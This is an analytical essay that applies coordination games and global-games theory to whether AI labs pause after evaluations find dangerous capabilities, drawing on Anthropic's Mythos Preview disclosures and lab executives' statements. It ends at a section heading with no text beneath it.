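# How public and private evaluation signals shape coordinated pauses among AI developers

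## The choice a lab faces when a test finds danger

AI labs, the companies that develop models at or near the frontier of capability, run evaluations to test what their models can do or tend to do. Some evaluations test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A worrying result gives a lab a reason to stop or slow its work on more capable models. But a lab that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and one of them may well build the dangerous model anyway. In a coordinated pause, several labs stop or slow down at once, each because it expects the others to. That expectation depends partly on what the lab thinks the others know, so it matters what each lab does with its own test results.

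Anthropic got such a result in early 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model inside the company on February 24. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and it could do so without human help. An attacker with access to the model could use it to find and exploit such flaws too.

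A lab whose test finds danger can keep the result to itself, tell other labs, or publish it. Anthropic did some of each within six weeks. On April 7 it published its test results and announced that it would not offer the model for general use, but would limit access to partners who would use it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the launch partners, all part of companies that develop their own AI models. OpenAI is not on the list. Many partners had already worked with the model for several weeks, so some rivals may have tried it before others had read about it. Some information had also already leaked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a blog post about the model's cyber risks that became public through human error.

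None of this amounted to a pause. Anthropic held back one model and went on developing the next ones.

### What rivals learn from a result

Rivals can learn three different things from a lab's test results, and not all of them favor a pause.

The most obvious consideration is how dangerous the technology is. Game theorists would treat the danger as an unknown quantity, θ, which every evaluation measures with some error. The higher θ is, the stronger the case for pausing. The danger concerns every lab, not only the one that ran the test, because models of similar power tend to have similar abilities. Anthropic warned that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread.

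Rivals also learn how advanced the lab is. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that its model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and had achieved the highest scores of any model so far on a range of coding tasks. It attributed the hacking skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, so a rival that believes the warning also has to believe that Anthropic is ahead, and may speed up in response.

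After labs announce a pause, evaluation results can help show whether a lab has really stopped. A lab that shows a much stronger model six months into the pause evidently kept training. A lack of published results is weaker evidence that a lab has stopped, since it can keep working and withhold its results. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, the firms may keep racing until disaster strikes, even when both would rather stop together.

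### What "public" means

In game theory, a private signal is evidence that only one player sees. A public signal is evidence that is common knowledge among the players, meaning that every player sees it, knows that every other player sees it, and so on without end. Whether a signal is public in this sense does not depend on whether the press has reported it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student mentions it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the rest know.

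People may act differently after hearing something they already knew, as another example from the encyclopedia shows. Two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own, so each knows that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until everyone with a messy face has wiped it. At the first ring, neither diner moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, concluded that her own face was messy, and wiped it at the first ring. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's failure to move at the first ring.

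Several labs can know of the same danger without knowing that the others know. Suppose three labs have each found, in their own tests, that their newest models can design a dangerous pathogen. Each may think that the other two have missed the danger and will continue development. If all three read out their results on a private call, the danger would become common knowledge among them without being made public. If the first lab instead told the other two separately, the second would still not know that the third knew. A public system card may also fall short of common knowledge. The one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages, and an executive who has read the chapter on hacking cannot be sure that her counterpart at another lab has.

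This gives three arrangements to compare. In the simplest, each lab keeps its results in-house, acts on its own private signal and guesses at the others'. A lab may also tell a government agency in confidence about a new capability, as the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, describes in a brief on information sharing. For rivals, this is the same as keeping the result in-house, unless the government passes it on or acts on it.

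Under club sharing, labs pass results to each other but not to the outside world. If every lab belongs to the club and all of them receive the same results, these are public signals in the game theorist's sense. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar arrangement. Its *FMF Information Sharing* says that member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which include chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and models that act autonomously. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared such information, but the examples it gives are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. Sharing these helps labs protect models they already have, but it falls short of telling a competitor that one's next model has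 dangerous abilities.

Publication reaches everyone, including labs outside the club. It also reaches governments, customers and investors, who do not decide whether to pause but can change how much a lab loses by pausing.

### Two labs and a choice

A simple game shows why evaluation signals should affect a pause. Two labs choose at the same time whether to pause or continue. The payoffs below are made up, and each cell lists the first lab's payoff first.

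| | Second lab pauses | Second lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **First lab continues** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A joint pause is best for both labs. A lab that continues alone takes the market but is exposed to the danger it creates, so its payoff is 2.5. The lab that paused alone is exposed to the same danger and loses the market, so its payoff is 0.

Both labs pausing and both labs continuing are Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither lab can do better by changing its own choice alone. If both pause, a lab that switches to continuing drops from 3 to 2.5. If both continue, a lab that switches to pausing drops from 1 to 0. Economists call this a coordination game. A third equilibrium, in which both labs choose at random, matters little here. The other two are stable because of strategic complementarity, which means that a lab benefits more from pausing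 when the other lab pauses too. Compared with continuing, a lab that pauses gains 0.5 if its rival pauses and loses 1 if its rival continues.

Pausing risks a loss twice as large as the possible gain, so a lab needs to be fairly confident that its rival will pause too. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 2.5p + (1 − p), so pausing is the better choice only when p is above two-thirds. At even odds, pausing is worth 1.5 and continuing 1.75, so the lab continues. If the rival reasons the same way, each lab gets 1 when both could have had 3, even though neither has made a mistake.

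News can raise p directly, as when a rival's intentions become clearer, or it can change the payoffs. Suppose a test result convinces a lab that the danger is worse than it thought, and that continuing alone is worth 2 rather than 2.5. The confidence it needs to pause then falls from two-thirds to one-half. News of progress can raise that threshold. If a lab comes to believe that continuing alone is worth 2.8, it needs p to be above five-sixths.

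A dangerous test result that both labs see can lower how confident each must be that the other will pause before it pauses itself. Each lab also knows that the result has had this effect on the other, which is a reason to raise p, its estimate of the chance that the other will pause. If a lab keeps the result in-house, its rival is no more willing to pause than before, so the lab has no new reason to expect it to. This is the basic case for sharing bad news. Global games, the branch of game theory used to work out which of the two equilibria players will reach, covers how far this case holds when labs see the danger imperfectly.

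### When knowing the rival does not help

Suppose instead that a lab that continues alone gets 4, and the rest of the table stays the same. Continuing then gets a lab 4 rather than 3 if its rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival continues. Continuing is better by 1 whatever p is, so both labs continue and get 1 each, though both would prefer the joint pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both labs to continue, and news about the rival's intentions can't change that, even if it makes a lab certain that its rival will pause.

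A penalty of more than 1 for breaking a pause would also give a lab reason to keep it, as would evidence of danger serious enough to lower the payoff for breaking it from 4 to less than the 3 it gets for pausing.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives the conditions under which one game becomes the other. It models two countries racing to build AI that can do most of the work people do. Each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger.

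A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger, c, is 1 and a coordination game when it is 3.

A greater danger does not guarantee restraint, though. It makes a joint slowdown stable, but a joint race remains stable too, because once one country has accelerated, both will bear the cost whatever the other does, so the other may as well accelerate. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared fear of catastrophe will produce cooperation only if the two sides can also establish common knowledge and verify what the other is doing. Their model assumes that both countries have the same information about the risk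 from the start, so it does not cover Anthropic's situation that February, when one lab had seen something that the others had not.

### What lab leaders say they would do

What lab leaders say is the most direct evidence of which of the two games the labs are in. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, adding that a pause by one company or country, or even by the whole West, would be no use. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

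Hassabis also appeared with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a session that Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) dates to January 20. Hassabis thought a somewhat slower pace might be good but would take coordination. Amodei, who expects faster progress, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had five to ten years.

Fudenberg and Koh take Amodei and Hassabis to mean that each firm would slow down, but only if its rivals did, which is the coordination game. Part of their evidence is weak. They attribute the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world" to Amodei, as does Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, but a machine-made transcript from the World Economic Forum attributes them to Hassabis. The speaker was responding to the moderator's hope that the technology would take a little longer, not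 to a question about pausing if others did. These problems matter little, since Amodei had already said that he would like more time.

The larger problem is that executives give up nothing by making such statements. Wright called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects the other companies to agree soon. An executive in a prisoner's dilemma could have given the same answer sincerely, because in both versions of the game a lab prefers a joint pause (a payoff of 3) to a joint race (a payoff of 1). The versions differ in what a lab would do after its rival had stopped, and a reply on a conference stage is poor evidence of that.

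The label journalists use doesn't settle which of the two games the labs face, either. Transformer called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in January. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* did the same in July, on the ground that everyone may be safer slowing down together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat, but that is true of both games.

Amodei gave a better clue when the moderator suggested that he could just slow down. He said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he added, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. Players need enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, where each is tempted to cheat even if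 the other keeps its word, but in a coordination game they need only assurance that the other will cooperate. So Amodei seems to see a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and something closer to a coordination game between Anthropic and Google. If he is right, shared test results could do a lot to help the American labs coordinate a pause, but would do little to help the two countries agree on one unless the results were alarming enough to change the payoffs.

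## Theory: how private signals settle whether labs pause

The payoff table for two labs has two stable outcomes, a joint pause and a joint race, but it doesn't determine which one the labs will reach. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found a way to choose between such outcomes by dropping the assumption that players know the payoffs exactly. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random and each player observes them with a small private error. They showed that, as these errors shrink, players in a two-player, two-action game have only one reasonable way to play.

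Nobody appears to have published a global-game model of an AI pause, so what follows is a new application of the theory, using the same made-up payoffs as before. The closest published model may be *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, in which each of two labs has a private warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project. Because the labs fear losing their place in the race, they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action.

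### The game at each level of danger

Let θ be the danger beyond what the original table included. It lowers each lab's payoff by θ if both continue and by θ/2 if only one does, so a lab that pauses alone halves the extra danger. At θ = 0, the payoffs are the original ones. A negative θ means the technology is safer than the table implies.

| | Second lab pauses | Second lab continues |
|---|---|---|
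| **First lab pauses** | 3, 3 | −θ/2, 2.5 − θ/2 |
| **First lab continues** | 2.5 − θ/2, −θ/2 | 1 − θ, 1 − θ |

Pausing instead of continuing changes a lab's payoff by 0.5 + θ/2 if its rival pauses and by −1 + θ/2 if its rival continues. When θ is below −1, both changes are negative, so continuing is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. When θ is above 2, both changes are positive, so pausing is dominant. When θ is between −1 and 2, each lab does best by matching the other, so it is an equilibrium for both labs to pause and also for both to continue.

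Other models of AI races have a similar middle region. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players must commit to being always safe or always unsafe. The only equilibrium is unsafe when the risk of disaster is below about 0.515 and safe when it is above about 0.921. Both equilibria exist in between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival countries, calls its middle region a "Trust Game" and treats the outcome there as dependent on diplomatic trust and signals of intent. Private errors in labs' signals can instead determine which equilibrium is reached.

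### How private errors leave one cutoff

Suppose each lab runs its own test, which measures θ with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. Before testing, the labs consider every value of θ equally likely. If a lab's test reads 1.9, its best estimate of the danger is therefore 1.9, and it thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be above or below 1.9.

As the danger grows, a lab can be less confident that its rival will pause and still do better by pausing. With the payoffs above, pausing is the better choice when the probability that the rival pauses is greater than (2 − θ)/3. This threshold is two-thirds at θ = 0, as in the original table, and zero at θ = 2.

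A lab with a reading above 2 pauses whatever it expects of its rival. A lab with a reading of 1.9 pauses if it thinks its rival is at least about 3% likely to pause. There is a 44% chance that the rival's reading is above 2, in which case the rival certainly pauses, so the lab pauses even if it assumes that the rival would continue at every reading below 2. The same reasoning holds for every reading down to 1.40.

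But then each lab knows that its rival will pause at any reading above 1.40, which makes pausing the better choice at any reading above 1.06. Further rounds lower this boundary to 0.85 and then 0.72. The same reasoning applies from the other end. A lab with a reading below −1 always continues, so a lab slightly above −1 has good reason to doubt that its rival will pause, and continues too. That boundary rises from −1 to −0.40, −0.06, 0.15 and 0.28. The two boundaries converge on 0.5, and the only strategy left is to pause at readings above 0.5 and continue below it. Game theorists call this procedure the iterated elimination of dominated strategies.

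The boundaries meet at 0.5 because a lab whose reading is exactly at the cutoff sees a one-half chance that its rival's reading is higher and that its rival will therefore pause. That chance is just enough to make pausing worthwhile when the danger, θ, is 0.5. If the labs used a cutoff of 1 instead, a lab at the cutoff would need only a one-third chance that its rival will pause but would still see a one-half chance, so it would want to pause at somewhat lower readings as well.

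In a symmetric game like this one, an outcome is risk-dominant if each player's action in it is the best choice against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. Carlsson and van Damme proved that players choose the risk-dominant outcome as the errors in their private signals shrink towards zero. Here that gives a pause threshold, θ*, of 0.5.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey of the field, works through Carlsson and van Damme's original example, which has two investors instead of two labs. Morris and Shin stress that the errors can be arbitrarily small. Two labs with very accurate tests and readings near 0.6 may both be sure that the danger is far below 2. They still pause, because the chain of reasoning starts from what each would have done at 2, and smaller errors only add steps to it.

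Executives probably don't reason like this, but Morris and Shin show that a much simpler rule leads to the same choices. An executive can estimate the danger, assume the rival is equally likely to pause or continue, and choose whichever option is better given those odds.

### The pauses that labs miss

When θ is between −1 and 0.5, the labs race even though a joint pause would be an equilibrium and would leave both better off. More accurate private tests would not help, because the cutoff is 0.5 however large the error is. A lab that spends heavily on evaluations and keeps the results in-house will know more about the danger, but it will be no more willing to pause at a given level of danger.

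More accurate private signals make it less likely that one lab pauses alone. If θ is 1 and the signal error has a standard deviation of 0.5, each lab pauses with a probability of 84%, and there is a 27% chance that only one does. If the standard deviation is 0.1, one lab almost never pauses without the other.

Labs could tell each other what they found, but their rivals would have reason to doubt them. Morris and Shin consider players who can describe their signals but can't prove what they say. Honest talk can bring about the best outcome as long as no player wants to talk the other into the risky action, here pausing, while avoiding it herself. The labs don't meet this condition. At θ = 0, a lab that continues gets 2.5 if its rival pauses and only 1 if its rival continues, so even a lab that has no intention of pausing has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Some information may still get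 through, but a rival should discount it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* similarly argues that exaggerated warnings undermine trust in shared evidence, and that a warning is most credible to rivals who can almost verify it themselves.

### If one lab's pause achieves nothing

The argument for a single cutoff relies on the strong assumption that, at some level of danger, a lab would pause even if it were sure its rival would continue. The assumption fails if every lab loses the full θ when any lab continues. A lab whose rival continues then loses θ whether or not it pauses, and pausing leaves it 1 worse off however large θ is.

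Pausing is now never dominant, so the chain of reasoning from above can't start, and a joint race is an equilibrium at every level of danger. The chain from below still works and, when errors are small, rules out pausing up to a reading of about 0.5. Beyond that, either outcome can happen, and the theory doesn't determine which.

Several models of AI races make this assumption. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a catastrophe falls on everyone, so it cancels out of each racer's decision about when to deploy. The paper concludes that warning shots alone will not deter the race. Fudenberg and Koh also model the risk as depending only on the most advanced technology, so the risk remains if one firm stops while the other keeps advancing.

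Hassabis said much the same at Davos, that a pause by one company would be no use. If he meant it literally, no result from Google DeepMind's own tests could be bad enough to justify pausing while others raced. The company would first need a reason to expect the others to stop, and a private signal of danger can't provide one if the others think as he does.

The less a lone pause reduces the danger, the less weight the cutoff of 0.5 deserves, at least in theory, and the more the outcome depends on what the labs happen to expect of each other. Suppose a lab that pauses alone removes a tenth of the danger. Pausing gains it 0.5 + 0.9θ if its rival pauses and −1 + 0.1θ if its rival continues. At even odds these average (θ − 0.5)/2, the same as when a lone pause halved the danger, so with small errors the cutoff is still 0.5. But pausing becomes dominant only at θ = 10, or at θ = 100 if a lone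 pause removes a hundredth of the danger. The labs may be certain that the danger could never be that great, and then the chain of reasoning behind the cutoff cannot start.

The risk-dominant outcome can also emerge as successful strategies spread through a population. *To regulate or not* (2019) compares how likely each strategy is to take over when everyone starts out playing the other. In this model, whether a disaster harms only the reckless developer or its competitors as well makes little difference, especially in races that end early. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result depends on a large population, and only a handful of frontier labs will ever face this decision.

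### Why confirmations may not be enough

Even if labs trust each other, passing on a warning and confirming that it has arrived may not solve the problem. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that coordination can fail however many confirmations the players exchange.

To adapt the example to labs, suppose the danger is equally likely to be mild (θ = −1.5, where continuing is dominant) or serious (θ = 0), and only lab A can learn which, from its own test. If the danger is serious, the labs' computers automatically exchange messages. A's computer alerts B's, B's confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, which ends the exchange.

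If B receives nothing, the danger is almost certainly mild, so B continues. If A has sent its message and heard nothing back, either that message or B's confirmation was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because B can only confirm it if it arrives. So A puts the chance that B knows of the danger at a little under one-half. A needs a chance of two-thirds to pause, so it continues. B is in the same position if it has sent its first confirmation and heard nothing, because A probably never received the confirmation and would then continue. The argument repeats for every later message. About half the time, at least 68 messages will get through, and the labs will still race.

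Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and two chief executives seem unlikely to behave this way after the tenth confirmation. But according to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never as a full group. A round of calls between pairs of labs may therefore be less helpful in coordinating a pause than one call that all the labs join.

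Greater danger removes the difficulty. At θ = 1, a lab needs only a one-third chance that its rival will pause. A can pause after sending its message even if it gets no reply, because the chance that B received the message is close to one-half. B can pause as soon as the message arrives. Imperfect messages hinder a pause only when the danger is below 0.5, the same cutoff that private tests produce.

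Dov Monderer and Dov Samet worked out in 1989 how close to common knowledge players need to be. As Morris and Shin explain it, a fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it true with probability at least p, everyone thinks with probability at least p that everyone else thinks so, and so on. At θ = 0, each lab needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will pause, so the relevant p is two-thirds. If it is common two-thirds belief that the payoffs are those of θ = 0, there is an equilibrium in which both labs pause, even if neither is certain at any level.

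However, a finite number of levels of confidence about each other is not enough for the labs to pause. Suppose both labs have readings of 0.2 and their tests have errors with a standard deviation of 0.018. Each lab is at least 99% sure that the danger is above −0.4, where a joint pause is an equilibrium. Each is also at least 99% sure that the other is that sure, and so on for ten levels. Both labs still race, by the earlier argument, because 0.2 is below the cutoff.

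Private tests never produce common p-belief that the danger exceeds a given level when p is above one-half. A lab whose reading only just reaches the threshold, wherever the labs set it, must assign a 50% chance to its rival having fallen short. So private signals can't support the pauses that require p above one-half, which are those where θ is below 0.5. A joint briefing could support them if each lab that followed it was at least two-thirds sure that the other had followed it too.

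### How far to trust the cutoff

The cutoff of 0.5 is for two identical labs. Morris and Shin show that the cutoff in their example stays the same for any number of players, because the reward for joining rises steadily with the number who join. A pause among AI labs might instead fail if a single lab defects. Suppose a lab's gain from pausing is 0.5 + θ/2 if all its rivals pause and −1 + θ/2 otherwise. A lab at the cutoff regards every possible number of pausing rivals as equally likely, so it puts the chance that all of them pause at one-half with two labs, one-third with three and one-fifth with five. The cutoff therefore rises from 0.5 with two labs to 1 with three and 1.4 with five. On these assumptions, each additional frontier lab makes a pause harder, even if it is just as cautious as the others.

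Labs also differ in how much they have to lose. Yildiz's MIT lecture notes, *Global Games*, state that a joint action by two unequal players is risk-dominant if the levels of confidence they need add up to less than one. If one lab has a lead that raises its payoff from continuing alone at θ = 0 from 2.5 to 2.8, the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At that cutoff, the leader needs 56% confidence and the follower 44%, so the follower's lower requirement partly offsets the leader's higher one.

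The theory is less reliable with three or more unequal labs. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that there is still a single outcome as the errors in private signals vanish, but that it can depend on fine details of those errors. Morris and Shin mention a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on whose information is better. The frontier labs are few and of unequal size, and some probably test better than others, so any exact cutoff for them is doubtful. The general reason for missed pauses, that each lab fears pausing alone, doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

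Real labs can also see their rivals' releases, and perhaps signs of their hiring and chip purchases. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, study people deciding whether to attack a regime or run on a bank, where each person gets a private and imperfect view of how many others are joining. If that view is precise enough, several equilibria return, because people who see others joining join too, which draws in still more. Among labs, visible restraint might sustain a pause even when θ is below 0.5, and visible racing might sustain a race even when θ is above it.

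The most basic objection is that the theorist chooses the outcome by choosing the errors. Carlsson and van Damme hold the initial uncertainty about θ fixed while the errors in the labs' tests shrink to zero, so the labs' initial beliefs stop mattering. Yildiz shows that if the initial uncertainty also shrinks, at a suitable rate, the cutoff can end up anywhere in the middle region, depending on the labs' shared initial guess. In 2007, he and Jonathan Weinstein proved a much more general result, that for any action a player could reasonably take, some small change in beliefs makes it the only reasonable one.

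The shift can be large even with ordinary numbers. Suppose the labs start with a shared guess about θ that has a standard deviation of 1, and their test errors have a standard deviation of 0.45. If the shared guess is 0.5, the cutoff stays where it was. If the shared guess is −1, each lab keeps racing until its own revised estimate passes 1.35, because it doubts that its rival's test was as alarming as its own. If the shared guess is 2, the labs pause at any revised estimate above −0.35. AI labs read the same papers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so they probably start from similar guesses.

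## Theory: what a result seen by every lab changes

A published test result is much like a shared starting guess about the danger. Every lab takes it into account and knows that the others do too. In the two-lab game, changing the shared guess moved the cutoff a long way. A model with many labs gives a formula for this effect that also covers results only the labs see.

### A model with many labs

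Morris and Shin developed the model for currency crises, in which speculators attack a central bank's currency peg and succeed if enough of them join. Here labs replace the speculators, and pausing replaces attacking. In the model, there are so many labs that no single one affects the outcome.

A pause holds if the share of labs that pause is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the danger. If θ is 0.3, 70% of labs have to pause. If it is 0.8, 20% are enough, perhaps because governments and investors then push the rest to follow. If θ is below 0, the pause fails even if every lab joins, and if it is above 1, the pause holds even if almost none do.

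A lab that pauses gets 1 − c if the pause holds and −c if it fails. A lab that continues gets 0. With c = 0.6, pausing gains 0.4 or loses 0.6, so a lab pauses only if it is at least 60% sure the pause will hold. The payoff of 0 is a reference point, since only the difference between pausing and continuing affects what a lab does. Racing may still be harmful, so the model can predict pauses but can't measure how much good they do.

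Each lab's own test gives it a private signal of precision β, and all labs see a public signal, y, of precision α. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a precision of 4 means an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before any results arrive, the labs consider every level of danger equally likely.

Suppose each lab pauses if its own reading is above some cutoff, x*. Two conditions link x* to the pause threshold, θ*. When the danger is exactly θ*, the share of labs with readings above x* must be just enough for the pause to hold:

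Φ(√β(θ* − x*)) = 1 − θ*

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Solving for the cutoff gives x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β.

The other condition concerns a lab whose reading is exactly x*. It must be undecided, which means that it puts the chance that the danger exceeds θ* at exactly c. Its best estimate of the danger is an average of x* and y weighted by their precisions, and this estimate has precision α + β. So

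√(α + β) × [(βx* + αy)/(α + β) − θ*] = Φ⁻¹(c)

Substituting the first condition into the second leaves one equation for the threshold:

Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (α/√β)θ* = √(1 + α/β) Φ⁻¹(c) − (α/√β)y

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2004) derives the same equation for attacks on a currency, with the scale of θ reversed. Without a public signal, α is 0 and the equation reduces to θ* = c. The threshold is then 0.6 however accurate the labs' own tests are, just as the cutoff in the two-lab game did not depend on the size of the errors.

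### Alarming and reassuring reports

Suppose the labs' own tests have precision 4 and someone publishes a report of precision 2, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the reported danger is 1, the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.38. If the reported danger is 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.83, and a pause fails at a danger of 0.7, for instance, where it would have held on private signals alone.

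A report makes a pause easier only if it is above about 0.66. This threshold comes from the lab that was undecided before the report, whose own reading was 0.73. A report of 0.66 is slightly less alarming, so it lowers the lab's estimate, but it also makes the lab surer of that estimate, and the two effects cancel out.

The size of the effect depends on how accurate the report is compared with the labs' own tests.

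| | Threshold after an alarming report (y = 1) | Threshold after a reassuring report (y = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Report of precision 2, private tests of precision 4** | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| **More accurate report (precision 4)** | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| **More accurate private tests (precision 16)** | 0.51 | 0.70 |

A more accurate report moves the threshold further from 0.6, while more accurate private tests move it closer. Metz (2003), in *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, proved this pattern for currency attacks. The exception is when the report is close to the dividing line, here between about 0.65 and 0.69, where improving either kind of information lowers the threshold.

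If a lab hopes for a pause after an alarming report, its rivals' good evaluation teams may therefore work against it. Rivals with better tests rely less on the report, so the threshold drops by less. After a reassuring report, the same teams help by keeping the labs from relaxing too much.

Metz concludes that more precise public information makes an attack more likely when the economy is in a bad state. For labs, the equivalent claim would be that better public reports make a pause more likely when the danger is high. Metz measures the likelihood of an attack by the threshold that follows a given report, and notes that reports tend to be bad when the economy is. The conclusion is less secure than it sounds because reports contain errors, and a misleadingly reassuring one can prevent a pause that would otherwise have held. Averaging over these errors gives the following chances that a pause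 holds when private tests have precision 4.

| Actual danger | No report | Report of precision 2 | Report of precision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0% | 12% | 19% |
| **0.5** | 0% | 33% | 36% |
| **0.7** | 100% | 62% | 57% |
| **0.9** | 100% | 92% | 82% |

In these examples, a policy of always publishing the report leads to more pauses when the danger is moderate and fewer when it is high. Doubling the report's precision strengthens both effects, because labs follow a more precise report more closely, even when it is wrong. The column without a report shows a sharper cutoff than a small group of labs would produce. With very many labs, the errors in private tests average out, so a pause holds whenever the danger is above 0.6. With five labs, the errors would not average out as well.

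As long as the equation has a single solution, a public report changes the outcome mainly when it is wrong. At a danger of 0.5, publication adds a pause only if the report of precision 2 puts the danger above 0.81, a large overstatement. If the report is exactly right, a pause holds whenever the danger is above about 0.62, almost the same threshold as with no report.

All this assumes that the report is published whatever it contains. Metz likewise assumes that the central bank fixes the precision of its reports before it learns the state of the economy. If a lab published only alarming results, its rivals would treat its silence as good news, and that silence would raise the threshold.

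### When one report supports both a pause and a race

An accurate report can give the equation more than one solution, as well as move the threshold. Suppose the report has a precision of 12, so that its error has a standard deviation of 0.29, while private tests still have a precision of 4. If the report puts the danger at 0.6, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.001, 0.53 and 0.998.

At the lowest threshold, a lab pauses unless its own test result is below −1.54. If the danger really is 0.6, almost no lab gets such a result, so nearly all of them pause. At the highest threshold, a lab pauses only if its own test result is above 2.45, so nearly all of them race. In both cases, each lab is acting sensibly given what it expects the others to do. The middle threshold, 0.53, is unstable. If labs expect a slightly higher threshold, they become less willing to pause, which raises the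 threshold further until it reaches 2.45.

With these precisions, both outcomes are possible if the report is between about 0.40 and 0.77. Below 0.40 only a high threshold is possible, and above 0.77 only a low one.

Whether this can happen depends on the slope of the left side of the equation with respect to θ*. The slope is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(θ*)) − α/√β, where φ is the standard normal density. Since φ is at most 1/√(2π), the first term is at least √(2π), or about 2.51. If α/√β is at most √(2π), the left side never slopes downwards and meets the right side once, whatever y is. If α/√β is greater, the left side rises, falls and rises again, so for some values of y it meets the right side three times.

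The condition compares the report's variance with the standard deviation of the private tests, so when those tests are accurate enough, even a less accurate public report can make both outcomes possible. When private tests have a standard error of 0.5, the report's error must be below 0.45, which is slightly better than a lab's own test. When private tests have an error of 0.1, a report with an error just under 0.20 is enough, though it is only about half as accurate as each lab's own test.

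But if the public report stays the same while private tests keep improving, eventually only one outcome is possible again. With a report of precision 12, this happens once the error in private tests falls from 0.5 to about 0.21. Angeletos and Werning explain that labs (in their case, speculators) with better private information rely on it more, which makes them harder for the others to predict and prevents them from coordinating on one of two outcomes.

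Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, studied the effect of making both public and private signals increasingly precise. The outcomes possible under common knowledge return if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the square root of the private signal's variance. For example, if the private variance falls by a factor of 10,000, the public variance has to fall by more than a factor of 100.

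A public report that makes both a pause and a race possible can help or hurt someone who wants a pause, depending on the danger. If the danger is 0.5, labs with only private tests will race, so the report creates a chance of a pause. If the danger is 0.8, they would have paused anyway, and the report makes a race possible. Metz notes that in the currency case, very precise public information creates some chance of avoiding a crisis even in a weak economy, but doubts that the added uncertainty would ever be welcome. That doubt seems less compelling for AI labs when they would otherwise be certain to race.

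The labs' expectations of each other then determine the outcome. In the two-lab game, a lab could gain by persuading its rival to pause and then continuing, so its rival had reason to doubt what it said. The many-lab model leaves out this incentive, because a lab that continues gets 0 whether or not the others pause. The model may therefore understate how hard the good outcome is to reach among real competitors.

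Nobody seems to have measured how accurate AI evaluations are in the sense the condition requires. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists a similar complaint among the criticisms of the whole approach: the argument for a single outcome depends on the relative precision of private and public signals, and it is unclear what these signals are in real life. For labs, it is hard even to say whether a given report counts as accurate, because a test may measure hacking skill very well and still be a poor guide to how dangerous the next generation of models will be.

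### Results that only the labs share

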